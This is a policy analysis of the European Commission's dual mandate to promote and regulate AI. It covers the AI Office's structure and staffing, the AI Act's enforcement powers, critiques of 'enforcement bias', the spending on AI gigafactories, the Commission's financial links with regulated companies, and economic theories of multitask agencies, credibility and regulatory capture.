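# The European Commission as both promoter and regulator of AI

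## The Commission's two roles in AI and why critics see a conflict

The European Commission is the executive of the European Union. Twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member state, run it as a "College" under Ursula von der Leyen, its president since 2019. The Commission proposes almost all EU laws, manages the EU budget, negotiates trade deals for the member states and, in some fields, enforces the law directly against companies. Departments called directorates-general, which resemble national ministries, do the daily work. DG CONNECT handles digital policy under Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Its officials describe their job on the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page: "We support, fund and regulate digital and frontier technologies".

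The Commission both promotes and regulates the AI industry, an arrangement called a dual mandate. It funds AI research and computing sites and urges European firms to use AI. Since 2 August 2026 it can also fine the developers of the most capable models for breaking the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Some critics want an independent agency to take over enforcement of the Act. Defenders of the present system reply that an agency would lack the Commission's expertise, legal powers and political weight.

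Under the 2024 AI Act, national authorities check most AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks and go into many products), as Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

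The Commission can demand documents and information from the companies that provide these models. It can also evaluate a model itself, and for that purpose demand access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or, as a last resort, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing information or access. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

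### Inside the AI Office

The AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, although news reports usually describe the Office itself as enforcing these rules. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made the Office part of DG CONNECT and subject to that department's annual management plan. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, explain that the Office, unlike an EU agency, has no legal personality, and that DG CONNECT's plan guides its priorities and share of resources. They add that it prepares decisions for the Commission but issues no binding ones itself. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, call it a "quasi-agency" because it has some discretion in its daily work but no formal independence.

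The preamble to the founding decision refers to a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing the risks. Article 3 contains the policing tasks, which are to develop tests for general-purpose models, monitor whether providers follow the rules, watch for unforeseen risks and investigate possible infringements. Articles 2(2) and 5 contain the promotion tasks, which require the Office to "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems", contribute to the EU's competitiveness and growth, and help other Commission departments use AI.

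Some of the Office's work both promotes and regulates AI. The Office encourages codes of practice, which model providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, and Article 4 requires it to set up forums where providers cooperate on drafting them. It also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. A regulator with no promotional role would probably do both, so they are poor evidence of a conflict.

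The decision treats enforcement as the AI Office's main task and calls the promotion tasks "additional". Novelli and colleagues likewise describe enforcement as the Office's primary mission and the rest as auxiliary. The Commission's publicity tends to put promotion first. Its *European AI Office* page opens with support for the development and adoption of trustworthy AI, then adds the protection of people against risks. *The European AI Office*, on the EU's open-data portal data.europa.eu, gives the mission as "To support those building Europe's AI future". Such publicity is weak evidence of how officials would decide a case, but it does show which role the Commission prefers to advertise.

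As of mid-2026, the AI Office's organisation chart listed six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Digital Watch's *EU launches AI Office to regulate AI development* described the work of the five original units at the launch in 2024. The Commission later added the sixth, for health.

| Unit | Work | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Uniform application of the Act, investigations, sanctions | Policing |
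| AI Safety | Risks of the most capable models and ways to reduce them | Policing |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Research funding; GenAI4EU, a programme for generative AI in industry and the public sector | Promotion |
| AI for Societal Good | International projects, e.g. weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Promotion |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Tracking AI trends, stimulating investment, support for testing and sandboxes | Promotion |
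| AI in Health and Life Science | To judge by its name, the use of AI in medicine and biology | Promotion |

Two of the Office's units enforce rules on AI and four promote its development and use. The count is a poor measure of effort, since one unit may be several times the size of another, but it shows that enforcement is the smaller part of what the Office is organised to do.

The founding decision has no rule that keeps the two enforcement units apart from the other four. It does not give them a separate reporting line or a protected budget, and it does not bar moving staff between the two groups. Under Article 8, the Office's operating costs come out of the AI budget of the Digital Europe Programme, which the preamble counts among the measures for promoting AI.

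The Commission also mixes the two roles when it presents its policies. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the law as part of a wider package to support the development of trustworthy AI, alongside the AI Continent Action Plan, a growth programme of April 2025. The AI Office's page lists the AI Omnibus, the law that simplified and delayed parts of the AI Act, under "Initiatives promoting the development and adoption of AI". The Commission thus presents a change to rules that the Office enforces as a way to promote AI.

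Virkkunen is politically responsible for both promoting and regulating AI. A 2026 interview with her in the ECA Journal, the magazine of the EU's Court of Auditors, is headlined "I want this continent to become an AI Continent". There is nothing improper in that, since von der Leyen made both promoting European technology and the AI Act part of her job.

The AI Act gives the power to fine to "the Commission" without naming a person, so it is not entirely clear who would sign a fine. The AI Office's founding decision gives it only the role of "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". Competition law is the nearest guide. There, the Court of Justice has allowed a single commissioner to order an inspection on behalf of the others, but it has required the full College of commissioners to adopt a decision that finds an infringement and imposes a fine. If AI cases follow that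 pattern, officials will send the requests and run the tests, Virkkunen will propose a draft decision, and all 27 commissioners, including those responsible for trade and industry, will have a vote on it.

### Who has to be independent, and from whom

The AI Act treats national enforcers differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, national authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must refrain from any action incompatible with their duties. Novelli and colleagues point out that the same article requires these authorities to have adequate money, staff and infrastructure, and that no equivalent clause covers the AI Office.

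Article 70 is not a very strong guarantee, however, because a government may give the tasks to whichever authority suits its administration, as long as that authority respects the principles. Consumer and digital-rights groups were evidently worried about this. CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* reports a joint letter, led by the European consumer organisation BEUC, that urged the Commission to ensure that the national authorities are independent. The letter did not call for the Commission itself to be independent.

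The EU treaties set the rules on the Commission's independence. Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be "completely independent" in carrying out its responsibilities and forbids commissioners to seek or take instructions from any government or other body. Article 245 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges member states to respect that independence and bars commissioners from other jobs while in office. The Court of Justice can remove a commissioner who breaches these duties.

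The EU treaties require the Commission to be independent, in language that is, if anything, more sweeping than the wording of Article 70. Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen, the most detailed recent critics, therefore go too far when they write that no equivalent requirement applies at EU level. However, the treaty language was meant to stop commissioners from acting for their home countries, such as France or Hungary. The treaties protect the Commission against outsiders but contain no barrier between its enforcement and its own policy aims.

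Suppose the AI Office finds that an American developer has hidden a serious safety incident, and the College receives the draft fine during tariff talks with Washington. A commissioner who asks colleagues to wait until the talks are over, or who argues that a fine would discourage investment in European data centres, has not taken instructions from anyone. A foreign government that threatens tariffs has not given an instruction in the legal sense either, and Article 245 binds only the member states. The treaty also does not protect commissioners from their own president, who can require any of them to resign.

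Independent regulators usually have legal protection from political instruction, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and separate funding. Scholars call this formal independence. The AI Office's staff, by contrast, work inside a department headed by a politician. Much of the dispute is about whether formal independence makes a regulator independent in practice.

### The critique as an argument

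Zenner and Koomen published *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026) on 1 September, a month after the AI Act's rules for models became enforceable. Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, and Koomen is an analyst of democracy and technology. A shorter version, *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (2026), describes the views as personal. The full paper covers EU digital law as a whole, with the AI Act as one case. Zenner and Koomen count 171 digital laws and 315 EU-level bodies that help govern, enforce or implement them. The Commission holds about a third of the 597 mandates involved, but only 18 of its mandates are for enforcement, and those cover 12 laws.

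The paper traces weak enforcement to five causes: foreign pressure on the Commission, political bargaining inside the EU, fragmentation among too many bodies, shortages of staff and skill, and governments that protect their own industries. Only the first two are squarely about a conflict of roles. A fully independent enforcer could still have too few engineers, or spend its time disputing jurisdiction with other regulators. Some of the paper's arguments for independence are therefore arguments for more money or simpler laws instead.

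Stripped down to the conflict of roles, the critique looks like this:

1. The Commission has aims in AI besides enforcing the AI Act, and its leaders answer for those aims politically.
2. In some cases strict enforcement would set those aims back.
3. No rule stops the people who decide such cases from taking those aims into account.
4. So some decisions will turn on something other than the law and the facts, and outsiders will not be able to tell which.
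5. Enforcement should therefore move to a body that does not have those aims.

Zenner and Koomen call the result "enforcement bias", which here means enforcing too little or too much for reasons other than the law and the facts of the case. The founding decision and the treaties confirm that the Commission has other aims and that no rule keeps them out of enforcement decisions. Evidence is needed to establish how often strict enforcement would damage those aims. The conclusion also requires a reason to think that a new agency would be less biased and no less capable, which the list does not supply. An agency can be timid, or too close to the companies it supervises, even if it has no industrial policy.

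Critics use the phrase "those aims" to cover at least three different claims, often in the same paragraph. The first is that the Commission is lenient with companies because it wants AI to succeed in Europe. The second is that it is lenient with American companies because it is negotiating with the American government. The third is that it holds so many powers at once that nobody can correct it. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

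### Trade diplomacy

Zenner and Koomen emphasize foreign pressure most. The Commission enforces digital law mainly against American companies while it negotiates trade and security with the United States, on which Europe depends for much of its digital infrastructure and for military guarantees. They cite two episodes. In 2025, after American tariff threats, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the market power of large platforms. In early 2026, von der Leyen personally ordered a delay to a fine over Google's search business that the competition department had already prepared, and more than thirty civil society groups called this a capitulation. Zenner and Koomen also suggest that the Commission may hold back before anyone threatens it, to preserve its freedom of action in foreign policy, which would be serious if true but is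 very hard to observe.

Neither episode involves the AI Act, but both matter here because the AI Office belongs to the same hierarchy. If a president can hold back a finished fine from one department, she can presumably hold one back from another. This complaint has little to do with the promotion of AI, since the competition department does not run an AI growth programme and, on this account, its fine was delayed anyway. Only taking the final decision away from the College would answer the complaint, so moving research funding and GenAI4EU out of DG CONNECT would not help.

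The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group have expressed a milder version of this worry. In their November 2026 statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), they urge the EU to maintain its vigilance "in the face of external pressures". They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them. In the summary, they call for effective enforcement of the AI Act but not for a different enforcer.

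### Many powers in one place

The complaint about concentrated power is less about any particular motive. Zenner and Koomen describe a Commission that sets the political agenda, drafts the laws, enforces them and then evaluates how well they work. They paraphrase the economist Mario Mariniello as saying that the Commission cannot be both a politically led executive and a credible regulatory watchdog. Mariniello has proposed an independent agency for the Digital Services Act, the EU law on illegal content and systemic risks online.

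Part of the conflict critics see comes from the Commission's bargaining with national governments. It needs their votes to pass a law or a budget, so it has a reason to spare a company that one of them cares about. Zenner and Koomen argue that companies notice this and come to treat compliance as negotiable. They cite the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels, which rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, and the five largest American platforms' meetings with the Commission, which together came to more than one a day. These figures are consistent with the argument but are weak evidence for it, because the EU passed several major digital laws in the period and companies would have lobbied over them whoever enforced them.

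The rest of the criticism concerns checks on the Commission. Article 112 of the AI Act requires an evaluation by August 2028 of whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and another by August 2029 of whether the EU needs a dedicated agency. The Commission carries out both, so it will be reporting on itself and on whether to give up some of its own power. Similarly, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, nine months before its own enforcement powers began. The proposal delayed some of the Act's rules and, as Marcelin notes, would also have widened the Office's reach to cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

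The Commission faces checks on its power. Parliament and the member states had to agree to the AI Omnibus, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU courts. These checks work much better against too much enforcement than against too little. A fined company has lawyers and a decision to appeal. If the Commission never opens a case, there may be no decision to contest, and the people who bear the risk may not know that it could have opened one. Novelli and colleagues add that outsiders can see little of how the Office's advice shapes the Commission's decisions, and they recommend publishing a record of it.

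### Promotion

The most obvious claim is that a body that wants AI to flourish will be reluctant to punish AI companies, but few critics seem to build their case on it. Zenner and Koomen mention the Commission's "structural inability to act simultaneously as industrial policy actor and impartial digital enforcer" only in passing, near the end of their argument for an agency.

Other critics come close to saying that the Commission's two roles conflict, but do not make that argument. In autumn 2026, Voss said that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). He was complaining that working methods were too slow for the technology, and he employs Zenner, so his view is not entirely independent of Zenner's. Four civil society organisations have complained about the Commission's choice of a special envoy for industrial AI, but they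 allege a conflict of interest in that appointment, not in the Commission's two roles (European Ombudsman, 2026, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*). Novelli and colleagues illustrate overlapping powers with an imagined dispute over a medical AI system, in which they cast the AI Office as the promoter, stressing the innovation, while the EU's data protection board insists on privacy law.

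Of the critics named here, only one pair makes the claim about the Commission's promotion of AI, and only briefly, and none bases an argument on it. These are a few prominent critics, though, and others have written about the AI Office. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times, whose article Uuk summarises, came closer to the claim when they found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation. But their finding is not quite the same, because a government with no AI programme of its own can also worry about competitiveness.

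The Commission replies that the two roles support each other. According to Uuk's summary, Virkkunen argued at a conference in the autumn of 2026 that the right kind of regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. This may well be true over ten years, but it is less helpful when the College faces an immediate decision about whether to restrict a model that thousands of European firms already use.

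A better reason to doubt the promotion claim is that the Commission mostly promotes one set of companies and polices another. Its programmes largely benefit European researchers, start-ups and firms that adopt AI, while the frontier developers, which build the most capable models, are largely American. A Commission determined to promote European AI might even be too strict with them. But the founding decision covers the roll-out and use of AI as well as its development, and much of the AI that Europeans use is American, so ordering the withdrawal of a leading model would hurt the Commission's own adoption goals. The French developer Mistral is the clearest example of a company in both sets. It provides general-purpose models, which the AI Act regulates, and it is the sort of European company that the AI Continent plan aims to help. A serious case against Mistral would therefore test the promotion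 claim more directly than cases against OpenAI or Google.

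## What budgets and staffing show about priorities

The European Commission has about 40 people checking the safety of the most capable AI models, and since February 2025 it has announced plans for €200 billion of investment in AI. Most of the €200 billion is private money that may never arrive, and some of the rest was already in the EU budget, so comparing the two figures is not enough to tell whether the Commission cares more about promoting AI or regulating it.

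### The money for promotion

Von der Leyen launched the €200 billion InvestAI initiative at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it. The total also included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing sites for training advanced AI models. The Commission said the first EU contributions would come from existing programmes for research, digital technology and investment guarantees. InvestAI was thus mainly a target for spending by others, with some relabelled EU money to attract it.

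The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025 and put computing power first. Some of it already exists in the "AI factories", centres attached to EU supercomputers where researchers and start-ups get computing time and technical help. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, counts 19 of them. The Commission puts EU and national spending on supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. That figure includes machines the EU ordered before it began to use the name "AI factories" in 2024. JUPITER in Germany, now the most powerful of these machines, was ordered in 2023.

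Two other initiatives add little new money. Apply AI, an October 2025 strategy to get industries such as health care and manufacturing to use AI, came with about €1 billion, again from existing programmes. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in 2026, should make it easier to build data centres. It consists mainly of rules, so any resulting investment would be largely private.

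Most of the new money would go to the gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven sites and put the total at €30 billion. About €10 billion would come from the EU and national governments, and the Commission hopes private investors will add the other €20 billion.

The EU has firmly committed only about 3% of the headline figure. It buys its supercomputers jointly with national governments through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which is also running the gigafactory call. In EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the EU commits €100 million to each of four medium sites and €200 million to each of three large ones, a total of €1 billion from its current long-term budget. It could add up to €4 billion when the sites expand, but only if its next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, provides the money. National governments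 must at least match each EU payment.

Even the €1 billion is a commitment to buy computing time later. Each consortium pays for its own gigafactory, at an estimated cost of at least €4–5 billion. The EU pays nothing for a gigafactory that is never built, because its purchases start only after the site passes a technical audit, which can be up to 18 months after the contract. The purchases are spread over five years, and EuroHPC JU caps them at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment.

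The programme is also running late. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of offers is only weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for large contracts tend to file at the last moment. In November, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The large sites got a further extension, to 30 December (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, 2026). The Commission still hopes to choose the winners in early 2027, and the target for the sites to start work is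 mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

### The people who check the models

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's safety unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Uuk notes that the New York Times put the number at about 40 by late September. India Today's *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) mentions 38 additional staff who will monitor AI companies. If all 38 had joined the safety unit by September, it would have had over 70 people. So some of them may belong to the regulation and compliance unit, or the Commission may not have filled the posts yet.

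The Commission does not publish a separate budget for the unit. If each staff member costs €150,000 a year, including pension and office, 40 people cost about €6 million a year. The Commission also uses outside experts, and in 2025 it invited bids for work worth about €9 million to help test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

| Activity | Public money | New or relabelled | Private money hoped for | Position in early December 2026 |
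|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion: InvestAI | Up to €50bn | First EU share from existing programmes | €150bn | Overall target that includes the gigafactories |
| Promotion: AI factories and supercomputers | €10bn, EU and national, 2021–2027 | Partly relabelled | Little | 19 AI factories |
| Promotion: gigafactories, first phase | €1bn EU, at least €1bn national | New purpose, existing EU budget | Part of €20bn | Bidding open, no contracts |
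| Promotion: gigafactories, expansion | Up to €4bn EU, at least as much national | New, if approved | Rest of the €20bn | Depends on the 2028–2034 budget |
| Promotion: Apply AI | About €1bn | Relabelled | Not specified | Spread over existing programmes |
| Promotion: Cloud and AI Development Act | Mainly rules | – | Most of any investment | Draft law |
| Enforcement: AI safety unit | About €6m a year (estimate) | – | – | About 40 staff |
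| Enforcement: outside help with testing | About €9m | – | – | Call for bids in 2025 |

The EU's firm payments for gigafactories would average €200 million a year over five years, about thirty times the estimated annual cost of the safety unit. This is a more meaningful comparison than €30 billion against 40 salaries.

### Financial links with regulated companies

The conflict would be more direct if the Commission had to police a company that one of its own projects depended on. A provider of general-purpose models could be in that position if it belonged to a gigafactory consortium, sold to one, rented space in a gigafactory, or used computing time that the EU pays for.

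No consortium has won a contract yet, and the tenders are confidential, but the members of two bids are known. El Derecho lists the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing as partners in Spain's bid. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton are bidding together for a Nordic-Baltic site. Neither group includes a frontier developer. Multiverse comes closest, because it compresses other companies' language models and releases the results, and it may count as a provider under the AI Act if it changes a model enough. French companies have also announced a bid, which may matter more because Mistral is French.

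The overlap is clearer among the suppliers. The Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure consortia can get the hardware they need. The Commission's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) describes the letters as a follow-up to the EU-US trade deal. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the call's rules push bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive chips. Nvidia also publishes its own general-purpose models, called Nemotron, so it probably has duties under the AI Act. If so, the Commission would be enforcing the Act against a company whose chips its largest AI project needs.

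Other model providers could also become suppliers. The EU will buy both raw computing power and ready-made AI services from the gigafactories. These services make up half of the computing time it first buys at the medium sites and 40% at the large ones, and include access to open-source or commercial AI models hosted at the site. A public office might therefore use a model from Google, OpenAI or Mistral through a gigafactory, at the EU's expense.

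The biggest customers may well be American. EuroHPC JU allows "hyperscalers", the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to act as anchor customers, which rent much of a site and so make it easier to finance. All three also provide general-purpose models and have signed the Code of Practice under the AI Act, according to CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). In a letter of March 2026, EAIF (2026), which represents European AI companies, had urged the Commission to reserve capacity for European users and let others in only where this served European interests.

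Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains why the Commission might have chosen otherwise. European demand alone may be too small at first to fill sites of this size, and bidders must show they have customers, for instance through letters of intent. Owners of European data centres already lease much of their new space to the three American companies because these contracts bring a faster return. At least one gigafactory bidder has very likely approached those companies.

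EU computing time is the one link that already exists. In its 2023 paper on its first model, Mistral 7B, Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer in Italy, for their resources. Multiverse won time on EU supercomputers in a Commission competition in 2024. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Mistral is now financing its own data centres by selling capacity in advance. The buyers are Caisse des Dépôts, a French state-owned financial institution, and four large European companies, including the chip-equipment maker ASML.

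### What the Commission would lose by fining a partner

The Commission would lose hardly any money by fining Google or Mistral. The EU will be a customer of the gigafactories but will own no shares in them, so a fine would not reduce the value of anything it holds. The fine would go into the general EU budget and reduce member states' contributions, so the AI Office would not gain from it.

The possible loss is political. For example, Google might agree to rent a third of a large gigafactory, and banks might lend to the consortium because of that lease. If the AI Office found a year later that Google had broken the AI Act, Google would be unlikely to abandon the lease over a fine. But it might decline to rent more space when the site expanded, and the expansion might then fail to attract investors. Von der Leyen has presented the gigafactories as central to Europe's technological independence,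 so an empty one would embarrass her. An order to withdraw a model would do more damage than a fine, especially if public offices were using that model through the site.

A company has the most leverage before it signs a contract. Bidders are looking for anchor customers and chips now, and the winners will sign during 2027, when the AI Office may also be bringing its first cases. A regulated company could use the period before signing to hint that its investment depends on lenient treatment, though there is no evidence that any company has done so.

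The Commission's promotion and regulation of AI are kept partly apart. EuroHPC JU is legally separate from the Commission, and its governing board, not the AI Office, will award the gigafactory contracts with advice from outside experts. But the Commission represents the EU on that board, and the commissioners who would vote on a fine belong to the institution that announced the gigafactories. This arrangement makes it less likely that an official who tests a model also negotiates with its developer, but the College of Commissioners still has both roles.

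### From money to motive

Building computing sites costs more than supervising companies, whatever a government's priorities are. A city that spends €500 million on a bridge and €1 million on inspecting it may still take safety seriously. The thirty-to-one ratio is therefore poor evidence that the Commission cares more about promotion than regulation.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a more useful comparison for the safety unit because it does similar work. It tests advanced models but cannot fine anyone, and in 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. The Commission's unit is small by comparison, especially since it has legal duties that the British institute does not. This is decent evidence that the unit has too few resources, but weaker evidence about the Commission's motives, because the European Parliament and national governments set the EU budget,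 and EU pay and hiring rules make it hard to compete with AI companies for engineers.

The dual mandate may add to the shortage. Since the Digital Europe Programme's AI budget also pays for the AI Office, money for testing models competes with money for promoting AI. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the Commission charges large platforms a fee for their own supervision. A similar fee for the most capable models would end the competition for funds without requiring a new agency.

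The shortage also makes slow enforcement harder to interpret. According to Uuk, Satariano and Kang of the New York Times found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. A sincere regulator with 40 staff could be expected to take about a year to investigate a developer with thousands of engineers. But a Commission that wanted to be lenient could keep the unit small, and outsiders could not tell the difference. The 38 additional staff count somewhat against the suspicion of deliberate leniency. If the gigafactory budget grew as planned after 2027 and the safety unit did not, that would be stronger evidence of bias.

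The companies' nationality further complicates the inference. The Commission funds AI partly to make Europe less dependent on American developers. Economía Digital's *La Unión Europea veta a las empresas chinas en la carrera* (2026) reports that the gigafactory call bars Chinese companies but lets American, British, Japanese and Indian ones take part. A European-controlled company must lead each bid. So the Commission needs American chips and perhaps American customers, but it wants to build up European companies.

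The Commission might therefore go easy on European developers. CFG reports that Mistral was among about 50 European companies that asked for a two-year pause before the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission kept to the date, and Mistral signed the Code of Practice. This is only mild evidence against favouritism, since a pause would have helped Google and OpenAI as well.

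If industrial aims shape enforcement, the Commission would probably treat Mistral more gently than an American developer that has committed the same breach, whereas trade diplomacy would favour the American developer. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek could expect little leniency in either case, because the Commission is not trying to build them up and has kept Chinese companies out of the gigafactories.

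## Why two roles might weaken enforcement: the theory

An honest official who wants AI to be safe might still enforce the AI Act too weakly if the same job includes promoting AI. Since the 1980s, economists have developed explanations based on what officials get credit for, whether companies believe a regulator's threats, and who controls the information. Only the first depends on a body having several tasks, so the other two can apply even to a regulator with no promotional role.

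### Visible and invisible results

Teachers who are paid according to test scores will probably teach more of what is on the test and less of what is not, such as creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses this example to introduce a general model in which a worker divides limited attention among several tasks and the employer can reward only what it can measure. A bonus for the measurable task makes the worker try harder at it, but also draws attention away from the other tasks. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

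In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applied this reasoning to American government agencies and concluded that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. The problem is much smaller when pursuing one goal also advances the other. His examples include the Federal Aviation Administration, which he describes as responsible for both expanding air travel and keeping it safe, and the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs quickly but keep unsafe ones off the market. Even an agency that is neither lazy nor corrupt, and wants exactly what the legislature wants, can neglect a goal in this way if the legislature cannot be sure of the agency's aims and judges it by its measurable results.

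The results of the AI Office's promotional work are easier to see than those of its regulatory work. A new computing site has a cost, an opening date and a ceremony for von der Leyen to attend. If the Office finds a dangerous flaw in a model and the developer fixes it, few people will know that the flaw could have caused an accident. Even the Commission would struggle to tell whether a year without accidents was the result of good supervision or luck.

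Career concerns may affect how EU officials divide their effort, even though they earn no bonus for each gigafactory. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) assumes that officials work mainly to impress future employers, superiors or voters. In its model, the result of a task is talent multiplied by effort. If officials put no effort into a task, superiors learn nothing about their talent from the result. Superiors then have no reason to look at the task and officials have no reason to start trying, so the neglect can persist. Close attention from superiors and hard work by officials can sustain each other in the same way. A forceful leader or a clear mission can determine which of the two outcomes occurs.

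Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, find that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues multiple missions, and weaker still when outsiders cannot tell which mission it is really pursuing. Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, examines central banks and competition authorities that take on climate policy. He warns of "mission substitution", where an agency that gets new tasks without new resources may take staff and time from its core work, especially if influential politicians care more about the new tasks.

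This theory fits the AI Office only in part. Fines are visible, so a Commission that wanted credit might be eager to impose a large one. Routine testing and follow-up are most at risk of neglect, but a separate safety agency might also neglect them in favour of high-profile cases. The Office also has separate units for safety and for research funding, which roughly matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's recommendation to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An engineer in the safety unit does not have to choose between testing a model and funding a start-up, though the people who divide money, posts and attention among the units, up to and including Virkkunen, still do.

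### Threats that companies do not believe

A regulator may sincerely promise to be strict and later have good reasons not to be. Suppose a developer skips safety tests that would have cost €10 million and releases a model that will cause €40 million of harm unless the Commission withdraws it. By the time the Commission finds out, thousands of firms use the model, and a withdrawal would cost them €60 million. A Commission that counts all these costs will leave the model on the market. If the developer foresees this, it will skip the tests, and society will lose €40 million so that the developer can save €10 million. If the developer had expected a withdrawal, it would have run the tests, and the Commission would not have needed to withdraw the model.

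Tirole analyses the same problem in state-owned companies. A company starts a project, overspends and asks the government for money to finish it. The government can't recover what was already spent, so it compares only the remaining cost with the benefit. Suppose finishing costs 100 and brings a benefit of 120, half of it revenue and half a gain to the public. The government pays because the benefit exceeds the cost, and managers who expect this have little reason to control their spending. Tirole proposes handing control to the finance ministry whenever a project goes over budget. If the ministry cares only about revenue, it refuses to spend 100 to get 60. Managers then try harder to stay within the budget because they believe the ministry would refuse.

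The equivalent for AI would be an enforcer that ignores lost investment and slower adoption. Tirole adds in a footnote that this works only if the prime minister does not routinely step in. A prime minister who takes over the decision and weighs all the goals together brings back the original problem.

The Brussels think tank CERRE recommends a popular compromise in *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), which is for the Commission to have separate teams for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy. Such teams might well protect the time and money for safety testing, but they would do little to make threats credible, because the College of Commissioners would still weigh all the goals together before it approved a fine. CERRE's more ambitious option, splitting the Commission into several bodies including a regulatory authority, would come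 closer to meeting Tirole's condition.

Political scientists have long used credibility to explain why governments delegate power. *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (Majone, 1996) argues that credibility is a reason for democracies to have institutions outside majority politics. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) tests whether credibility explains the spread of independent regulators in Western Europe.

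### Capture by the regulated companies

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they are supposed to control, which economists call capture. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) explains capture as a result of unequal information. Its model has a company, an agency that supervises it and a legislature that relies on the agency. The company knows its true costs, and the agency sometimes discovers them. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can falsely report that it found nothing. When disclosure would cost the company money, the company will offer the agency something in return for silence.

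The company may offer officials the prospect of a job, friendship, help from a politician or an absence of public criticism, but rarely a bribe. Such favours usually cost the company more than they are worth to the officials. For example, if officials' silence is worth €100 million to a company and it must spend €4 to give them €1 of benefit, it can offer favours worth at most €25 million to them. The legislature can keep the agency honest by making honesty worth more than that to officials, or by reducing what the company gains from their silence. Laffont and Tirole expect that legislatures will in practice reduce the company's gain, often through rigid rules that leave officials little discretion.

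The supervision of AI models has a similar structure. A developer knows the most about its model, the AI Office knows less, and the commissioners know very little. If the Office's engineers found evidence of danger but reported that their tests were inconclusive, almost nobody could contradict them. Some of those engineers could probably earn much more at the companies they supervise.

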